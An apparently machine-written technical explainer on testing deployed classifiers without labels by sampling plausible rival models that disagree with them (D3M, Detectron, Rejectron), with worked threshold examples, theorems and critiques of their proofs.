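# Testing a trained model on unlabelled data by sampling the plausible models that disagree with it most

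## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Disagreement-based monitoring checks a machine-learning model after its release, when the right answers for new inputs are not yet known. The model under test is called the *base model*. A tester collects other models that fit the same training data about as well, picks the one whose outputs differ most from the base model's on the new inputs, and checks whether that difference is larger than the same search produces on familiar data. If it is, the training data do not determine the answers on the new inputs, and the base model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its current accuracy. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. The idea also applies to *policies*, which map situations to actions and include classifiers as the one-step case.

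Hospitals are a typical setting. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks, updated daily. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, training the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and testing it on data from 2019 to 2020, a period that ran into the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can fully score a day's forecasts until two weeks have passed, and the hospital then needs more time to record and report the outcomes. During this delay, the hospital keeps using the model while its patients change.

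Two weeks is a short wait in some fields. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay in getting labels at several days for credit card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical outcomes. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier handled 300 cases a day while the data drifted in 20 steps of about 1.7 days each. Its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm that needed labels sounded several steps late when the labels were a week behind, and didn't sound before the simulation ended when they were a month behind. The label-free monitors gave no reliable signal either.

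Engineers often watch the model's inputs and outputs instead, and treat a change in them as a proxy for lost accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers. The proxy can be hard to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the warnings from a widely used sepsis model before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a warning on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the warnings off after nurses complained of too many. But hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra warnings may have been right. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, and the count of warnings alone cannot show whether it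 fell.

### Shifts that do harm and shifts that do not

The *training distribution*, P, is the population of cases the training data came from. The *deployment distribution*, Q, is the population of cases the model is used on. *Covariate shift* is a change in which inputs occur, while the correct label for each input stays the same. For example, more of the patients may be very old, but a patient with a given record faces the same outcome as before.

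The correct labels can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a new treatment might save patients whose records look exactly like those of patients who used to die. No calculation on the inputs alone can detect this kind of change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a test in which the link between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not, and every label-free measure stayed exactly the same. Disagreement between models can't detect such a change either, because the models' outputs depend only on the inputs. The method therefore assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the link between inputs and labels does not.

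A *deteriorating shift* is one that makes the base model err more often than it does on the training distribution: err(f; Q) > err(f; P), where f is the base model and err is its share of wrong outputs. Many shifts don't meet this condition. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trained a model for the same two-week mortality task on hospital data from before 2018 and tested it on data from each later half-year. Patients, laboratory values and treatments all changed, especially during the pandemic, yet performance hardly dropped. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with more and more patients over 85, performance fell clearly.

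Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) note in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that one reason a shift can be harmless is that developers often build some tolerance into the model. For instance, they may train an image classifier on altered copies of its pictures so that it copes with a wider range of inputs than the training set contains. A statistical test that only compares old inputs with new ones does not account for this tolerance. Harm also does not always show in the overall figures. After one of the Toronto hospitals ran two common blood tests less often, Subasri and colleagues found that performance fell most for particular groups of patients, such as those with respiratory disease.

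### Rival models and how to count their disagreements

Many models can usually fit the training data about equally well, but they may disagree on inputs that the data do not cover. The *well-performing set*, written H_p, contains every model in a chosen class whose error on the training distribution is below a set limit. A *candidate model* is an alternative to the trained model that is meant to belong to this set, and the *candidate pool* is the collection of candidates that a given method can actually train or sample. Nobody can search all of H_p for a neural network, so methods use the pool in its place.

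One way to fill the pool uses Bayesian statistics. The tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over models before any data, and then gives more weight to the models that make the observed training labels likely. The result is the *posterior*. Models that fit the training data badly have little weight in it, so a random draw is usually a plausible rival. D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), the monitoring method of Nguyen and colleagues, draws its candidates from the posterior, whereas Detectron, the test of Ginsberg and colleagues, trains each candidate to disagree.

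The *disagreement rate* of a candidate h on a batch of m inputs is the fraction of those inputs for which h(x) ≠ f(x). The *maximum disagreement rate* is the highest rate of any candidate in the pool on that batch, and calculating either rate requires no labels.

### A worked example with thresholds

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) illustrates the theory of disagreement with a very small class of models that also works as an example here. Each input is a number between 0 and 1. Each model has a threshold z and outputs "positive" for inputs at or above z and "negative" for inputs below it.

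Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], with all labels negative in the lower interval and positive in the upper one. The base model is the threshold at 0.5. It has zero error on the training distribution, as does every other threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. With an error limit of zero, H_p is this whole range, and a uniform prior over thresholds gives a posterior that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6.

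Suppose the new inputs are spread evenly over the gap [0.4, 0.6]. The candidate at 0.6 disagrees with the base model on every input between 0.5 and 0.6, which is half of them, and the candidate at 0.4 disagrees on the other half. No candidate disagrees on more than half, so the maximum disagreement rate is 0.5. If the new inputs fall in [0.9, 1] instead, every candidate outputs "positive" and the rate is 0. Both batches are distributed very differently from the training data, so a test that compared input distributions would flag both, while a test based on disagreement flags only the batch in the gap.

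What the tester has learned about errors depends on the true threshold, and any value from 0.4 to 0.6 is consistent with the data.

| New inputs | True threshold | Maximum disagreement rate | Base model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0.9, 1] | anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs, the outputs and the alarm are identical in the first three rows. If the true threshold is 0.5, the base model is right every time; if it is 0.6, half its outputs are wrong. A high disagreement rate therefore shows only that errors are possible. The disagreement rate of 0.5 is an upper limit on the error rate, but only because the true rule is one of the candidates.

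Covariate shift does not close the gap. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the classifier, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift fix how labels depend on the new inputs. Covariate shift fixes this where the training data cover the new inputs, as they do in [0.9, 1], but not between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no training labels.

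Nguyen and colleagues write in their conference slides that deterioration "will occur" if a batch's maximum disagreement rate could not have come from familiar data, but it does not occur in the first row of the table. The formal condition behind D3M, *disagreement-based deterioration*, is easier to meet than deterioration in the ordinary sense, because it requires only that some model in H_p disagrees with the base model more often on the new distribution than on the training distribution. Every deteriorating shift meets this condition, provided that the true labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the chosen class of models, but so do some harmless shifts. Disagreement-based deterioration is present in all three gap rows, including the one with no errors.

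### Averaging, maximising and listing disagreements

Researchers put disagreement to different uses, and the threshold example gives a different number for each.

Averaging over the candidates gives a measure of uncertainty. Thresholds that give the opposite output to the base model's hold half the posterior weight for an input at 0.5 and a tenth for an input at 0.42. The average over the whole gap is 0.25, which is also the expected error rate if the posterior fairly describes what the tester knows, though it often doesn't. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large comparison in which groups of separately trained networks generally gave the best uncertainty estimates, and every method's estimates became less reliable as the shift grew.

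An alarm for a batch is based on the worst case, so it uses the maximum disagreement between the trained model and any plausible model. The idea goes back to *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. Their algorithm takes labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples and returns a classifier that may decline to answer on some inputs. It chooses which inputs to refuse by finding models that fit the training data but differ on the test data. Ginsberg and colleagues turned this search into a statistical test for a whole batch. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) restates their method, which trains a critic to disagree with the base model on the new data and flags the shift as harmful if the critic succeeds significantly more often than it would on familiar data.

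The maximum can catch a problem that the average hides, for instance when one plausible candidate in a hundred disagrees strongly with the base model and the rest mostly agree with it. However, the maximum also depends on how many candidates the tester samples. In the example, one random draw from the posterior disagrees on a quarter of the gap on average, while the highest of ten draws averages about 0.45 and the highest of a hundred comes very close to 0.5. Raw figures from Detectron and D3M are not directly comparable, because the two methods count disagreement differently. Detectron counts an input if *any* of its candidates disagrees there, so the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 together would score 1.0 on a batch where the best single candidate scores 0.5. D3M uses the single candidate's rate.

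The remaining use is to keep the list of disputed inputs and test them. Hanneke defines the region of disagreement of a set of models V as

DIS(V) = {x : some h₁ and h₂ in V have h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)},

and credits Cohn, Atlas and Ladner with the basic rule for exploiting it: go through the unlabelled inputs one at a time and ask for a label only where models that fit all the earlier labels still differ. An input that a tester picks for this reason is a *probe*. In the example every input inside the gap qualifies, while a label for an input at 0.95 would teach the tester nothing. A label at 0.5 cuts the range of possible thresholds from 0.2 to 0.1, and two more well-placed labels cut it to 0.025. Probes can also settle what the alarm leaves open. If the true threshold is 0.6, the label for an input at 0.55 comes back negative and exposes an error; if it is 0.5, the label comes back positive and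 the base model was right. For a policy, the probes are situations in which a candidate would act differently, and the tester can run those situations in a simulator.

### The steps in order

1. *Define the harm.* The tester decides which errors matter and how large a rise would call for action. A plain disagreement rate treats a missed death and a false warning alike, which may not suit a hospital.

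2. *Obtain candidates.* This means choosing a class of models and an error limit, then training rivals or drawing them from a posterior.

3. *Select.* On any given batch, the tester finds the candidate with the highest disagreement rate and records that rate.

4. *Calibrate.* The tester repeats the selection on many batches of familiar data that played no part in training. The resulting maximum disagreement rates form the *calibration distribution*, and the alarm threshold is a high percentile of it. Zero would be the wrong baseline in practice, because real candidates make some errors. If the limit in the threshold example were 5% instead of zero, H_p would widen to the thresholds from 0.36 to 0.64, and the maximum disagreement on familiar data would be about 0.05. Batch size and the number of candidates have to match those in later use, as Nguyen and colleagues stress for D3M, or the comparison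 is unfair.

5. *Test.* A new batch arrives without labels, the tester computes its maximum disagreement rate in the same way, and the alarm sounds if the rate exceeds the threshold. In the hospital, staff might then pull the charts of the disputed patients for a clinician to review.

6. *Check the pool.* A pool that held only thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 would reach a rate of just 0.05 in the gap, where the full set reaches 0.5, and a tester could mistake that for good news. A pool full of poorly fitting models errs the other way, with disagreements that say little about the new data.

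## Deciding what disagreement can show about errors

A high disagreement rate matters to a hospital only if it is evidence of wrong forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues define deterioration in two ways, by errors and by disagreements, and try to prove that the definitions coincide under certain conditions, but only half of the proof works. Their theory covers only models with two possible outputs, under covariate shift, although they also run D3M on problems with more classes.

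### Two definitions

Let H be the chosen class of models and g the true labelling rule, which returns the correct label for every input. The error err(f; P) is the share of inputs from P on which the base model f differs from g. As before, *deterioration* means that err(f; Q) > err(f; P).

The other definition puts a rival model in the place of the unknown g. Write D_P(h) for the share of inputs from P on which a candidate h and the base model give different outputs, and D_Q(h) for the same share on Q. Write ε_f for the base model's own error, err(f; P). The well-performing set is then

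H_p = {h in H : err(h; P) ≤ ε_f},

so every member is at least as accurate as the base model on the training distribution. *Disagreement-based deterioration* is present when D_Q(h) > D_P(h) for at least one h in H_p. A tester can estimate D_Q(h) without labels, but not err(f; Q).

### More errors mean more disagreement

Suppose the base model f has deteriorated, the true rule g belongs to H, and g has not changed since training. Then g makes no errors on P, so it belongs to H_p and can serve as the candidate. It disagrees with f exactly where f is wrong, so D_P(g) = err(f; P) and D_Q(g) = err(f; Q). Because f has deteriorated, D_Q(g) is larger than D_P(g), which meets the definition of disagreement-based deterioration.

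The same argument limits how much the error can have risen. Let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement that any well-performing model shows:

ξ = max over h in H_p of [D_Q(h) − D_P(h)].

Since g is one of these models, err(f; Q) − err(f; P) ≤ ξ. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) give a bound of this kind for models that keep learning from a stream of data, and note that nobody can compute the worst rival exactly. In 2023, Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg used a similar inequality to derive a numerical error bound.

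The proof fails if the true rule lies outside the class. In the threshold example, suppose the new inputs fall between 1 and 1.2 and their correct label is negative. No threshold model can represent a rule that switches back to negative. Every candidate outputs "positive" there, so the maximum disagreement rate is 0 even though the base model is wrong on every one of these inputs.

It also fails if the inputs do not fully determine the labels, which is normal in medicine. For example, suppose one group of patients has a 10% risk of death, another has a 40% risk, and a model predicts survival for everybody. If the records contain no other useful information, no model can do better. If the high-risk group then grows from a tenth of all patients to half, this covariate shift raises the error rate from 13% to 25%. But any model that predicts death for either group would have done worse on the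 training distribution, so H_p contains no model that disagrees. The theory of D3M excludes this case by assuming that each input has one correct label.

### More disagreement need not mean more errors

Lemma A.1 in the appendix of Nguyen and colleagues is meant to supply the converse. It uses the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs. The lemma assumes that this distance is at most κ and that the true rule has not changed. It then states that the two definitions are equivalent if

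D_Q(h) − D_P(h) ≥ 2(κ + ε),

where ε is the error limit for the well-performing models.

No shift can satisfy this condition. The left-hand side is the difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the set of inputs on which h and f disagree, so it cannot exceed κ. The right-hand side is at least 2κ, which is larger than κ unless κ is zero, and then P and Q are the same distribution. The paper's own proof applies this limit to the same set, yet the lemma requires a difference at least twice as large. When the new inputs of the threshold example fill the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, κ is 1 and ε is 0, so the lemma requires the two probabilities to differ by 2, but they differ by only 0.5.

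Nguyen and colleagues left the condition unchanged in the version they posted on 4 November 2025 with the conference footer. Requiring a smaller difference would not fix it. Suppose that the base model and the true rule are both the threshold at 0.5, and that a share κ of the new inputs comes from between 0.5 and 0.6 while the rest look like the training data. The candidate at 0.6 then shows an increase in disagreement of exactly κ, the most that the distance allows, even though the base model makes no errors. Any requirement that a shift can meet is therefore compatible with perfect accuracy. To infer errors from disagreement, a tester needs labels or an extra assumption about which candidates are close to the truth on the new inputs.

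When two models with two possible outputs disagree on an input, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) traces this way of validating models to work by Madani and colleagues in 2004. In the gap, the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6 disagree on half the inputs, so at least one of them is wrong on a quarter or more, though the calculation does not show which one.

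A few labels can settle that. If w is the share of disputed inputs on which the base model is wrong, then

err(f; Q) − err(h; Q) = (2w − 1) · D_Q(h).

Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs. Their error rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and labels for the other 900 inputs would not affect the comparison. If labels for the disputed 100 show that the base model got 70 wrong and its rival got 30 wrong, the base model's error rate is 4 points higher. *Pay Only for Disagreement* uses this fact to decide whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces, with as few labels as possible. But this only compares the two models. If both are wrong on many of the inputs where they agree, the base model may have deteriorated badly and still have the lower error rate.

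### The idealised test

The theorems behind D3M concern disagreement-based deterioration, so the failure of Lemma A.1 does not affect them. They apply to an idealised version of D3M that can find, for any batch, the member of H_p that disagrees most with the base model. The alarm threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration distribution, which is the 95th percentile if α = 0.05. The real D3M samples candidate models instead of finding the one that disagrees most, and some of those candidates fall outside H_p.

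A tester also cannot observe a candidate's true error on P, only its error on n training examples. The idealised test therefore admits a candidate only if its error on those examples is at most ε_f − ε₀, where ε₀ is a safety margin against models that fit the sample by luck.

As batches grow, the maximum disagreement rates settle at fixed values:

ε_p = max over h in H_p of D_P(h) on familiar data,

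ε_q = max over h in H_p of D_Q(h) on new data.

The test in effect checks whether ε_q > ε_p. This differs slightly from checking whether ξ > 0, because ξ compares each candidate with itself, while ε_p and ε_q may come from different candidates. The authors accept the difference because measuring ξ directly would require the training data after deployment, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping patient records with the model.

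The quantities are related by

ξ ≥ ε_q − ε_p ≥ ξ − 2ε_f.

The left-hand inequality holds because the candidate that reaches ε_q has disagreement of at most ε_p on familiar data. Its disagreement therefore increases by at least ε_q − ε_p, so ξ is at least ε_q − ε_p. For the right-hand inequality, a candidate and the base model can disagree on familiar data only where one of them is wrong. Each is wrong on at most a share ε_f of that data, so ε_p is at most 2ε_f. Also, ε_q is at least ξ, because an increase in disagreement cannot be larger than the final level.

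### How the class of models changes the result

The size of ξ depends on the models as well as on the shift. To show how, Nguyen and colleagues construct an artificial labelling task. Half the inputs come from P and carry the base model's outputs as labels; the other half come from Q and carry the opposite outputs. A model that does well on this task agrees with the base model on familiar inputs and contradicts it on new ones. Its error on the task is

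½ [1 − (D_Q(h) − D_P(h))],

so the best model in H_p has error ½(1 − ξ). An unrestricted classifier would contradict the base model exactly where an input is more likely under Q than under P, and would have error ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance. Let η be the difference between these two errors. Subtracting one from the other gives

ξ = TV − 2η.

The increase in disagreement is thus the size of the shift minus a penalty for what the well-performing models cannot represent. When the new inputs fill the gap in the threshold example, TV is 1 and ξ is 0.5, so η is 0.25, because a single threshold can contradict the base model on only one side of 0.5. When the new inputs fall between 0.9 and 1, TV is still 0.875, but ξ is 0 because every well-performing model gives the same answers there.

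A more flexible class has a smaller η. But if H also contained models with arbitrary outputs inside the gap, ξ would rise to 1 while the base model's errors stayed the same. The authors acknowledge this trade-off, noting that most shifts count as deteriorating when the class is very complex. A rigid class has the opposite problem. Neves and colleagues used a related test, based on disagreements within a group of models, to compare groups of 100 small neural networks with groups of 100 decision trees that grow as data arrive. On one artificial stream with abrupt changes, the networks needed 490 inputs on average to detect a change and raised no false alarms, while the trees needed 2,000 and raised 18. Neves and colleagues attribute the trees' results to their rigidity, since such trees learn mostly by adding branches and hardly adjust existing ones. However, some of the changes in their streams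 altered the correct labels, so the experiment does not isolate covariate shift.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems use the *VC dimension*, a measure of a class's flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. For thresholds it is 1. The VC dimension of H is d, and that of H_p is d_p, which can be much smaller.

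For false alarms, the claimed result is that without disagreement-based deterioration the alarm sounds with probability at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(d − nε₀²)),

whatever the batch size. The O hides a constant factor, and the term it belongs to shrinks quickly as the number of training examples n grows. If ε_q is strictly below ε_p, the rate falls below α for large enough batches.

Under the theorem's narrow definition of a false alarm, an alarm in the gap counts as correct even when the true threshold is 0.5 and the base model makes no errors. The theorem therefore does not show that D3M ignores harmless shifts in general.

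Even in its narrow sense, the claim for every batch size is too strong. Suppose the base model always outputs "negative", which is correct for all familiar inputs except the 5% that lie in a region A. Each of 20 candidates outputs "positive" in A and also in a region of its own that familiar inputs never reach. The new inputs are spread evenly over those 20 regions and are all truly negative. Every candidate disagrees with the base model on 5% of inputs both before and after the shift, so there is no disagreement-based deterioration, and the base model's error drops from 5% to zero. But the highest disagreement count among the candidates tends to be larger on new data, because the candidates no longer all disagree with the base model on the same inputs and the maximum is taken over 20 different counts instead of one. With α set to 5%, the alarm sounds for more than a quarter of new batches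 of 20 inputs, and for nearly two-thirds of very large batches.

The proof doesn't account for this because it uses an upper limit on how far the familiar rates rise above ε_p as the alarm threshold, but the actual threshold can be lower. Large batches still prevent false alarms when ε_q is clearly below ε_p.

For true alarms, the theorem states that if ε_q > ε_p, the alarm sounds with probability at least

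(1 − β) · [1 − O(exp(d − nε₀²))],

where β is the miss rate the tester will tolerate, provided the batch is large enough. The required number of new inputs, after some rearrangement, is proportional to

[√(d_p + ln(1/α)) + √(d_p + ln(1/β))]² / (ξ − 2ε_f)².

| Quantity | What happens to the number of new inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Increase in disagreement, ξ | A larger increase needs fewer |
| Base model's error, ε_f | A larger error needs more |
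| Flexibility of the well-performing set, d_p | A more flexible set needs more, roughly in proportion once d_p is large |
| Tolerated false alarms, α, and misses, β | Stricter limits need slightly more |
| Training examples, n; margin, ε₀; flexibility of the whole class, d | No direct effect, but they decide whether the guarantee holds |

The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the formula gives only relative numbers of new inputs. With ξ at 0.5, testing a base model that errs on 15% of familiar inputs takes four times as many new inputs as testing one that errs on 5%. For a class with d_p = 1, tightening both α and β from 5% to 1% increases the number of new inputs needed by about 40%. Raising d_p from 1 to 100, with both limits at 5%, multiplies that number by about 26.

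The training set can be the tighter constraint. The exponential term is small only if n is well above d/ε₀². A linear model with 20 input variables has a VC dimension of 21, so with a margin of 0.02 it needs more than about 50,000 training examples, ignoring constants. A neural network with a VC dimension of a million needs more than 2.5 billion. The authors recommend the guarantees for linear models, forests and other classes of manageable dimension, and only the experiments support their neural-network results.

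The formula for new inputs also requires ξ > 2ε_f, a condition the theorem does not state. The proof replaces ε_q − ε_p with ξ − 2ε_f, which is valid only when ξ − 2ε_f is positive. Because the formula squares this difference, it still gives a batch size when the difference is negative. With a base error of 10%, it gives the same batch size for ξ = 0.05 as for ξ = 0.35, though the smaller increase may be undetectable.

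A rise in error cannot exceed ξ, so if the base model's error rises by more than 2ε_f, the condition ξ > 2ε_f holds and a large enough batch will trigger the alarm. This argument alone guarantees detection only if the error rate more than triples, for example from 10% on familiar cases to more than 30% on new ones.

### When the test has almost no power

The test can miss smaller rises in error. If disagreement-based deterioration is present but ε_q is no larger than ε_p, the theory gives a true positive rate of only O(α), so the alarm is about as rare as it is on familiar data. More inputs do not help, and a looser alarm threshold catches more harmful shifts only by allowing more false alarms.

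The threshold example produces such a case when the base model is worse. The training inputs are again spread evenly over [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], and the true threshold is 0.4. Suppose the base model's threshold is 0.7. It wrongly outputs "negative" between 0.6 and 0.7, an error rate of 12.5%. Every threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 does at least as well, so H_p is wide, and the candidate at 0.3 disagrees with the base model on 25% of familiar inputs.

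Now suppose 20% of the new inputs fall evenly in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest fall between 0.9 and 1. The base model is wrong on everything in the gap, so its error rises from 12.5% to 20%. The candidate at 0.4 is right on all of it, so its disagreement with the base model rises by the same amount. But no candidate can disagree with the base model on more than 20% of the new inputs, which is below the 25% that the tester found on familiar data.

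| | Base model at 0.7 | Base model at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar inputs, ε_f | 0.125 | 0 |
| Well-performing thresholds | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Highest disagreement on familiar inputs, ε_p | 0.25 | 0 |
| Highest disagreement on new inputs, ε_q | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Largest increase for one candidate, ξ | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Error on new inputs | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an alarm, batches of 100, α = 5% | below 1% | almost 100% |

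A more accurate base model helps because it lowers the error limit for the competing models. With the base model at 0.5, ε_p drops to zero, and any disagreement on new inputs is easy to detect. The test then flags almost every batch, even though this base model makes only half as many errors on the new inputs as the other one.

Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion and advise training base models to high accuracy on familiar data. This advice is less useful when the task itself is hard. If no model can forecast deaths with less than 10% error, further training will not shrink H_p, and the tester can't rule out moderate harm from the absence of an alarm.

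### Changed labels with unchanged inputs

All these results assume that the true rule stays the same. If the rule changes but the distribution of inputs does not, refining the candidates or the threshold will not help. An alarm that uses no new labels depends only on the new inputs, the stored models, the stored calibration rates and perhaps some random numbers. The change in the rule does not affect the distribution of any of these, so the alarm still sounds at its ordinary false positive rate, whether the base model is now always right or always wrong.

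In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7 after training, while inputs still come from [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1]. A base model at 0.5 is now wrong on everything between 0.6 and 0.7, an eighth of all inputs. The candidates between 0.4 and 0.6 still agree with it on every input, so the maximum disagreement rate stays at 0. The proof that errors imply disagreement no longer applies, because the new true rule would have made errors on the training data and so is not in H_p.

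Inputs and correct labels can also change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift and counts it as detectable without labels, but the alarm responds only to the change in inputs. Two hospitals with the same new mix of patients would have the same chance of an alarm even if only one had also introduced a treatment that made the old forecasts wrong.

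*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a 2024 benchmark study by Lukats and colleagues that confirmed this limit. In that study, existing label-free detectors missed changes in the link between inputs and labels unless the inputs changed too. A monitor can avoid the limit if its candidate models keep training on newly labelled cases, because the models then bring information from those labels into the test. In the hospital, that means waiting two weeks or more for the outcomes.

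## Training candidate models to disagree

The idealised test needs the well-performing model that disagrees most with the base model on a batch of new inputs. The most direct way to look for it is to train a candidate on both the training data and the new inputs, rewarding it for matching the known labels and for disagreeing with the base model on the new inputs. Researchers built tests this way before they turned to sampling. Direct search is still the standard for judging a sampling method, because no well-performing model in a sample can disagree with the base model more than the one a perfect search would find. Real searches can miss that model, though, which can make the base model look safer than it is.

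### Refusing the disputed inputs

An attacker who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times, pushing the error rate on the new data close to 100%, however accurate the classifier was in training. *Beyond Perturbations* concludes that a classifier can be protected against arbitrary new inputs only if it can decline to answer and has access to the unlabelled new inputs before deciding which to decline.

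The paper calls this setting *PQ learning*. Given n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rej(P) + err(Q) ≤ τ,

where rej(P) is the share of familiar inputs that it refuses, err(Q) is the share of new inputs that it answers wrongly, and τ is a small tolerance. The definition limits refusals on familiar data because nobody can promise few refusals on new data. If all the new inputs lie far from the training examples, refusing every one of them may be the right response. The refusal rate on new data can exceed the rate on familiar data by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

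The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, handles models with two possible outputs:

1. Train the base model f to make as few errors as possible on the labelled examples.
2. Build an artificial data set. It contains every training example n + 1 times, labelled with f's output, and every new input that the algorithm has not yet refused once, labelled with the opposite of f's output.
3. Find the model in the class that makes the fewest errors on this data set.
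4. If this candidate disagrees with f on no more than a share τ of the batch, counting only inputs not yet refused, stop.
5. Otherwise, refuse every input on which the candidate and f differ, and return to step 2.

The copies force the candidate to agree with f on the training data, because disagreeing on a single training example adds n + 1 errors, while disagreeing on all n new inputs avoids only n. Each round that doesn't end the procedure removes more than a fraction τ of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/τ such rounds.

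In the threshold example, suppose the base model's threshold is 0.5 and the new inputs fill the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. The first candidate might be the threshold at 0.6, which disagrees with the base model between 0.5 and 0.6, so Rejectron refuses the inputs in that range. The second candidate is then the threshold at 0.4, and Rejectron refuses the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5. A third search finds no more disagreement, so Rejectron stops, having refused only the gap. If the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1 instead, the first search finds no disagreement and Rejectron refuses nothing.

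The guarantee on errors again requires the true labelling rule to belong to the chosen class. If f were wrong on unrefused inputs making up more than a share τ of the batch, the search would not have stopped, because it could have picked the true rule, which disagrees with f on all of those inputs. The guarantee on refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training example, and a class of limited flexibility is unlikely to allow it to accept all n training examples while refusing many other familiar inputs.

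With d for the VC dimension, the paper sets the tolerance to

τ* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new data is then at most 2τ* and the refusal rate on familiar data is at most τ*. For threshold models, where d = 1, and δ = 5%, 10,000 training examples limit errors to about 19% and refusals to about 9%. A million examples lower these limits to about 2.2% and 1.1%. The usual bounds, which apply when the new data come from P, shrink roughly in proportion to d/n. The bounds here shrink only with √(d/n), and the paper proves that no learner can beat this slower rate for every class. Another theorem gives a similar guarantee when an adversary picks the new inputs with full knowledge of the base model and the algorithm.

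Noisy tasks are harder. If the best model in the class errs on up to a share η of both familiar and new data, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on new data and its refusal rate on familiar data will both stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

Everything above also assumes that step 3 finds the best model exactly, which no standard way of training neural networks guarantees. If the optimiser misses a strong candidate, Rejectron may stop too early and keep answering inputs that f gets wrong. The artificial data set is also huge, with up to n² + 2n examples, or more than 3 billion for the 56,000 handwritten letters in the paper's experiments.

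Those experiments used a much simpler procedure, which trained one classifier to tell familiar letters from new ones and refused the letters that looked new. In one test, an adversary took a misclassified example of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. The procedure achieved low error and few refusals on familiar letters, while SelectiveNet, an existing method that chooses what to refuse without seeing the new inputs, failed on the copies. This supports using unlabelled new data, but the experiments did not test the full Rejectron algorithm.

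### Detectron's constrained search

Ginsberg and colleagues designed Detectron to overcome three limitations of Rejectron: it handles only two classes, its data set grows with the square of the training set's size, and nothing in it prevents overfitting. They replaced the exact search with a *constrained disagreement classifier*. This is a candidate of the same type as the base model, trained with the same algorithm, that has similar accuracy on unseen familiar data and disagrees with the base model on as much of the batch as possible.

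With two classes, the tester can train for disagreement by flipping the base model's label. With more classes there is no single opposite label, so Detectron uses the *disagreement cross-entropy*. If the base model's output is f(x), there are K classes and the candidate gives class c the probability p_c, the loss on a new input is

ℓ_dis = −(1/(K − 1)) · Σ ln p_c, summed over all classes c other than f(x).

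This loss reaches its minimum, ln(K − 1), when the candidate gives f(x) no probability and divides all of it evenly among the other classes. Maximising the ordinary training loss, −ln p for the base model's label, would be simpler, but that loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training could keep lowering p on inputs where the candidate already disagrees. For random forests and other models that do not learn by gradient steps, the tester can copy each new input K − 1 times, give each copy a different label other than f(x), and weight each copy by 1/(K − 1).

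The full objective adds the two kinds of loss:

Σ over training examples of the ordinary cross-entropy + λ · Σ over new inputs of ℓ_dis, with λ = 1/(|Q| + 1),

where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. A counting argument motivates the weight. Give the candidate one point for each correct training example and λ points for each new input on which it disagrees with the base model. A batch of 50 inputs gives λ = 1/51, so disagreeing on the whole batch earns 50/51 of a point, which is less than one training example is worth. Rejectron's n + 1 copies set the same ratio, but Detectron needs no copies.

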